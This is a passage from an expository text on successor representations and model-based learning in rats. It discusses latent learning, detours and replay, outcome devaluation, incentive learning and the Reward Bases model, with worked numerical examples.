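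The most informative comparison is between the late-fed rats on day 12 and the always-fed rats on day 2. Both had eaten in the maze once, but only the late-fed rats had explored it for more than a week. A model-free learner would gain little from that exploration. Under the one-step temporal-difference rule, the value of the food moves back one junction per run, so it would take at least 14 rewarded runs to reach the first junction. An SR learner can learn its expected visits without any food. When food appears, changing one reward weight updates the values of all the junctions together. A planner that stores single steps would do equally well, so the result doesn't show whether the rats used an SR or a planner.

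The ten days may not have been entirely free of reward. Ormrod (2008) notes that the unfed rats also improved somewhat, and being taken out of the maze after a run may have been pleasant enough to teach them a little. Tolman and Honzik also drew their three groups from two separate studies. Neither point explains why errors fell so suddenly after one meal.

### How exploration shapes later learning

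Some kinds of exploration help rats more than others. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, set out to explain two such findings. In an experiment by Karn and Porter (1946), some rats explored a maze for five days, and each visit ended when they reached the place where food would later appear. Other rats explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they happened to be. Both groups later learned the route to the food faster than rats that had not explored, and the first group learned fastest.

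Sutherland and Linggard (1982) tested rats in a pool with a hidden platform. Rats that had already been on the platform in its final position found it quickly. Rats that had been on a platform in the wrong place were at first slower than rats that had only swum in a different pool, but they became faster than that group once they had learned the correct position. They seem to have learned something useful about the surroundings from their earlier experience of the pool, but also to have formed a misleading expectation of where they would end up.

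Menezes and colleagues reproduced these designs with a neural network that learns successor features. Their agents explored a 10-by-10 grid or a copy of Tolman's maze for 50 trials without reward, then had 50 trials with a reward of 5 at the goal. In targeted exploration, a trial ended at the future goal. In continuous exploration, it ended when time ran out. In mistargeted exploration, it ended at a wrong location, and the researchers tested this only in the grid. All three kinds of exploration led to faster learning than none, and targeted exploration gave the best initial performance. With camera-like images as input, the mistargeted agents did worst in some of the earliest rewarded trials, much like the rats in the pool.

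To find the source of the difference, the researchers multiplied the targeted and continuous agents' successor features at the end of exploration by the same correct reward, 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Any difference in the resulting values must come from ψ. The targeted agents had higher values far from the goal, and in Tolman's maze they chose the best action more often.

Menezes and colleagues attribute this to the policy dependence of the SR, but ending a trial at the goal does not by itself change which action looks best. The expected number of visits to the goal is the discounted chance of getting there, multiplied by the expected number of visits once there. What happens after arrival affects only the second factor, which is the same for every starting place. Suppose a rat wanders at random along a track with three places, A, B and C. From A and C it can only go to B, and from B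 it goes either way equally often. With γ = 0.9, the expected visits to C are:

| After reaching C | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial ends | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1 |
| The rat wanders on | 2.13 | 2.37 | 3.13 |
| The rat stays in C | 6.81 | 7.56 | 10 |

If food appears at C, a rat at B should go there in all three cases, because the rows differ only in scale. A larger scale can still help an agent whose network is only partly trained, because it makes the differences between places larger relative to the network's errors. In the simulations, the agents with targeted and mistargeted exploration replayed extra steps from the goal to itself, to imitate the time that rats spend in a goal cage. These steps correspond to the bottom row. The agents with continuous exploration did not replay such steps, so some of the advantage of targeted exploration may come from the extra replay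 and not from the path the agents took.

Policy dependence in the stricter sense requires the rat to change its route. If it turned from B to C on four visits out of five, the top row's count for B would rise from 0.76 to 0.86. Menezes and colleagues suggest that a slight shift of this kind happened during targeted exploration. The learned reward weights were close to but not exactly zero, so as the agent came to expect more visits to the goal, it became more inclined to go there.

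As a control, the researchers gave the same exploration to an agent that learns action values and replays stored experience. The kind of exploration made no difference to this agent, and they conclude that the effect depends on the specific properties of the SR. But the agent is a weak substitute for a planner. While every reward is zero, such an agent has almost nothing to learn about values, and the researchers say that it failed to build a model of the transitions during exploration. A planner that had stored single-step transitions might also have benefited from the right kind of exploration.

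One-way doors also change how much exploration helps later learning. In a 1933 experiment by Daub, rats that had explored a maze without doors later did better than rats that had not explored, if the maze still had no doors. If one-way doors stopped the rats from turning back during learning, the two groups did about equally well. Menezes and colleagues added a case that Daub had not tested, with doors during exploration but none afterwards. The successor agent then mastered a maze without doors within a limit of 500 steps per trial, which it could not do after exploring without doors. Its expected counts were wrong for the new maze because they came from one where it could not turn back. But they led it forwards, which helped it more than accurate predictions of aimless wandering would have.

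### Blocked paths and replay

Russek and colleagues simulated a stricter version of latent learning, in which the agent never walked to the reward before the test. It explored a maze at random for 25,000 steps and then learned about a reward of 10 by starting on the rewarded square 20 times. An ordinary SR learner immediately preferred the shortest route from the maze's starting square to the reward, but a model-free learner did not, even though the researchers let it look one step ahead.

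In a detour test, the agent learned to reach a reward, and the researchers then put a wall across its path. The agent met the wall 40 times from the neighbouring square but never on a journey from the start. Like the household robot with its locked dock door, the ordinary SR learner still set off towards the wall from the start. Together with policy revaluation, the tests separate three learners that all use an SR:

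| How the learner updates its expected visits | Latent learning | Detour | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its own journeys | solves | fails | fails |
| By rebuilding them from single steps and its old policy | solves | solves | fails |
| By replaying remembered steps | solves | solves, with enough replay | solves, with enough replay |

For each remembered step, the replaying learner moves its old forecast towards the forecast for the action that now looks best in the next state. In the corridor with rooms A and B, this repairs an outdated forecast. After the reward of 10 has moved to B, the agent's forecast for walking down the corridor is still (0.81, 0). Suppose it remembers the step from the corridor to the fork. Turning to B now looks best at the fork, and the forecast for that turn is (0, 0.9). Discounting this by one step gives a target of (0, 0.81). With a learning rate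 of 0.5, a single replay changes the corridor's forecast to (0.405, 0.405). Walking on then has a predicted value of 4.05, which is enough for the agent to pass the side door with its reward of 1.

The forecast is harder to repair this way after a path is blocked, because the agent also remembers walking the path when it was open. Replaying those memories would restore the old forecast, so Russek and colleagues made their agent replay recent steps more often than old ones.

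An agent with too little time for replay can still solve latent learning, but it fails the other two tests. If rats use this method, preventing replay should impair their ability to take detours more than their response to changed rewards. In two experiments, researchers suppressed the brain activity that accompanies replay while rats rested, and the rats then learned mazes more slowly. As Russek and colleagues point out, a learner that used replay to update its stored values would also have slowed down.

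The evidence on detours is thin. Russek and colleagues call Tolman and Honzik's original results "quite mixed". In several later studies, animals chose the shortest remaining route, but they had discovered the blockage on a journey from the start, and even an ordinary SR learner can correct its forecast along the way. New shortcuts are a better test, and rats sometimes take them, but they may be exploring or heading for something they can see. It is therefore unclear whether rats make the detour errors that an ordinary SR predicts.

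### Food that loses its appeal

The evidence is clearer when the food's value changes but its location does not. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, while another kind arrived regardless of what the rats did. The researchers then made one kind unpleasant by pairing it with an injection that causes nausea. The lever delivered nothing during the test, so the rats could not learn from new results. Rats pressed less if the earned pellets had been paired with nausea than if the free ones had.

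This procedure is called outcome devaluation. Both groups of rats had felt equally sick, so sickness alone cannot explain the difference. The rats must have stored which food the lever produced and combined this with the food's new value. A purely model-free learner would have kept pressing, because it had never pressed the lever and received an unpleasant pellet.

Rats do not always adjust so readily when their needs change. In *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (1994), Dickinson and Balleine review experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food when they were not hungry. When the rats were later made hungry and tested without food, they pressed more only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry. Likewise, rats trained while hungry kept pressing at a high rate after they had been fed, unless they had previously eaten the food when full. Dickinson and Balleine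 call this incentive learning, meaning that an animal learns how much a food is worth in a particular state of need by experiencing the food in that state.

Incentive learning may also have contributed to the original devaluation result. Adams and Dickinson paired the pellets with nausea several times, so the rats had chances to taste them after the first bout of sickness. Balleine and Dickinson (1991) paired a sugar solution with nausea only once, and their rats reduced their pressing only if they tasted the solution again before the test (*Instrumental Performance following Reinforcer Devaluation Depends upon Incentive Learning*).

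These experiments are the strongest animal evidence for an error in the reward term while the animal's knowledge of consequences is intact. To illustrate their logic with invented numbers, suppose half of a rat's lever presses produce a pellet, and a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat and 2 to a sated one. A sated rat that has never eaten the pellets in this state predicts 0.5 × 10 = 5 from a press, but the true value is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The rat correctly expects 0.5 pellets per press, so the whole error of 4 is in the reward term. Eating the pellets away from the lever corrects the reward weight, but it could not correct a wrong pellet count because it teaches the rat nothing about what the lever does.

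An error in the reward term can come from a false belief about a food rather than a wrong objective. The rat may want whatever food suits its present state but not know that these pellets are less enjoyable on a full stomach. The split counts this as a reward error because the rat correctly predicts whether a pellet will arrive but misjudges its worth. Similarly, if a robot had learned the wrong reward for its dock, further experience of the dock would correct the error, but a robot that valued green tiles for their own sake would not change in this way.

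### A sudden appetite for salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) presented rats with two levers that served as signals. The rats received a pleasant sugar solution directly into the mouth when one lever appeared and an extremely unpleasant salt solution when the other did. The experimenters then injected drugs that imitate severe salt deprivation, a state these rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, before tasting salt in their new state.

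Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, explain this with a model that learns a separate value for each type of reward, such as food, water or salt. The total reward is a weighted sum, r = Σ mᵢrᵢ, where rᵢ is the amount of reward type i and mᵢ is the animal's current need for it. The animal learns each value Vᵢ by the usual temporal-difference rule, with a separate prediction error δᵢ, and computes the total value as V = Σ mᵢVᵢ. If one unit of salt follows the lever after one step and γ = 0.9, the lever's salt value is 0.9. With a need of −5, the lever is worth −4.5. If deprivation changes the need to +5, the lever is immediately worth +4.5, with no change to the stored 0.9.

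These separate values are successor features under another name. The basic features are the amounts of each reward type, ψ is the list of values Vᵢ, and the reward weights are the needs mᵢ. Millidge and colleagues describe the model as a compressed SR that keeps only the dimensions relevant to reward. In a room of 36 squares with three kinds of object, the model stored 108 numbers, compared with 1,296 for a full SR, and adapted about equally well when a different object became valuable. It can't adapt to a reward that its chosen types don't describe. For the salt experiment, the researchers had to assume that rats have an inborn salt value and track it even when they don't need salt.

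The simple model has the opposite difficulty with incentive learning. If hunger directly sets the weight for food, a rat that has just eaten its fill should press the lever less straight away, but the rats that Dickinson and Balleine describe did so only after eating the food while full. The findings may differ because the two experiments measured different behaviour. Robinson and Berridge recorded approach to a signal, a Pavlovian response that depends on what the signal predicts. Their rats did not have to do anything to receive the salt solution. Pressing a lever for food is instrumental, because the food depends on the action. Bodily needs may change the value of signals directly but change the value of an action's outcome only through experience. Salt may also be a special case, a need that evolution has equipped animals to recognize without practice.

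Recordings of dopamine neurons provide further evidence for separate values. Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain that many researchers link to prediction errors. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey that saw signals for juice or banana. Seven of the neurons responded more strongly to the value of one type of reward than to the value of the other. None of 1,000 analyses with randomly shuffled reward types found as many, but data from one animal are limited support for a general theory.

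In another experiment they modelled, rats ate one of two rewards until they were full. On the first trial afterwards, dopamine rose less when the lever signalling that reward appeared. The model accounts for this change because the lower need reduces the lever's value before the lever delivers anything. But the rats had eaten that reward as they became full, so they also had an opportunity for incentive learning. The salt experiment is a cleaner test because the rats in it had no such opportunity.

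### Needs that affect what an animal learns

A second version of the Reward Bases model makes learning itself depend on need. Fish that first met a signal for food when hungry later chose it more often than an equally good alternative that they had met when sated. To explain such findings, Millidge and colleagues multiply the prediction error by the need. The resulting update is

ΔVᵢ = αmᵢ²δᵢ,

where α is the learning rate. An animal whose need is a tenth as strong therefore learns a hundred times more slowly, and one with no need at all learns nothing about that reward. Salt can still acquire a value while it is unpleasant, since the square of −5 is positive.

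This version makes it harder to diagnose why an animal fails to respond to a new need. Suppose that a rat learns about a lever when it has almost no interest in food, and later presses little when hungry. According to this model, the stored forecast is wrong, because Vᵢ for food is still close to zero at the lever. According to Dickinson and Balleine's account, the food's weight is wrong. Either error would make the rat press too little, but eating the food elsewhere should help only if the weight is wrong, because the rat can't learn from it that the lever produces food. The rats in the incentive-learning experiments did press more after eating the food while hungry, which supports an error in the weight.

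### Other reasons to keep pressing

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants may have neither a wrong forecast nor a wrong weight. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Adams found that rats pressed less after the food was devalued if they had earned 100 pellets during training, but not if they had earned 500. Psychologists usually explain this as a habit, in which the sight of the lever triggers the press without reference to the food. A model-free value learned over hundreds of presses would have the same effect, and an observer could not split the error in that value into occupancy and reward terms.

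Lesion experiments suggest that habits and flexible choices depend on different brain circuits. Russek and colleagues summarize experiments on two neighbouring parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Rats with damage to the inner part stopped adjusting their behaviour to devalued food, while rats with damage to the outer part kept adjusting even when long training would normally have made them inflexible. A change in training or a lesion can therefore produce the same persistent lever pressing as a lack of incentive learning.

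Another possibility is that some pressing that looks deliberate is a Pavlovian response, in which the rat approaches the lever because it has often preceded food. An experimenter can check this by training the rat to push a single lever left for one food and right for another, then devaluing one of the foods. If the rat stops pushing only in the direction that earned the devalued food, attraction to the lever would not explain why.

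Latent learning has a similar problem, because knowledge gained in exploration can help later learning without being part of a value. Tsurumi and Morita (2025), in *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods*, simulated an agent with one part that estimates values and another that chooses actions. The agent learned an SR by wandering without reward and then had to find a reward in an open grid. Giving the SR to the part that chooses actions sped up learning much more than giving it to the part that estimates values, so an observer would have been wrong to credit the faster learning mainly to better value estimates.

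An experimenter can narrow down the possibilities by seeing what ends the unwanted pressing:

| Why the rat keeps pressing | Experience that should reduce pressing |
|---|---|
| It overrates the food in its present state | Eating the food away from the lever |
| It wrongly expects the lever to produce another food, which it still wants | Finding out what the lever really produces |
| It presses out of habit | Many presses that lead to the unwanted food or to nothing |

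The last two experiences both involve the lever, so they are harder to tell apart. Devaluing the other food would help, since only a rat that expects that food from the lever should then press less. Failure to adjust is compatible with every row of the table. Recovery after tasting the food with no lever present is much more specific, which is why the case for a reward error is stronger in the incentive-learning experiments than in those where rats merely continue to press.
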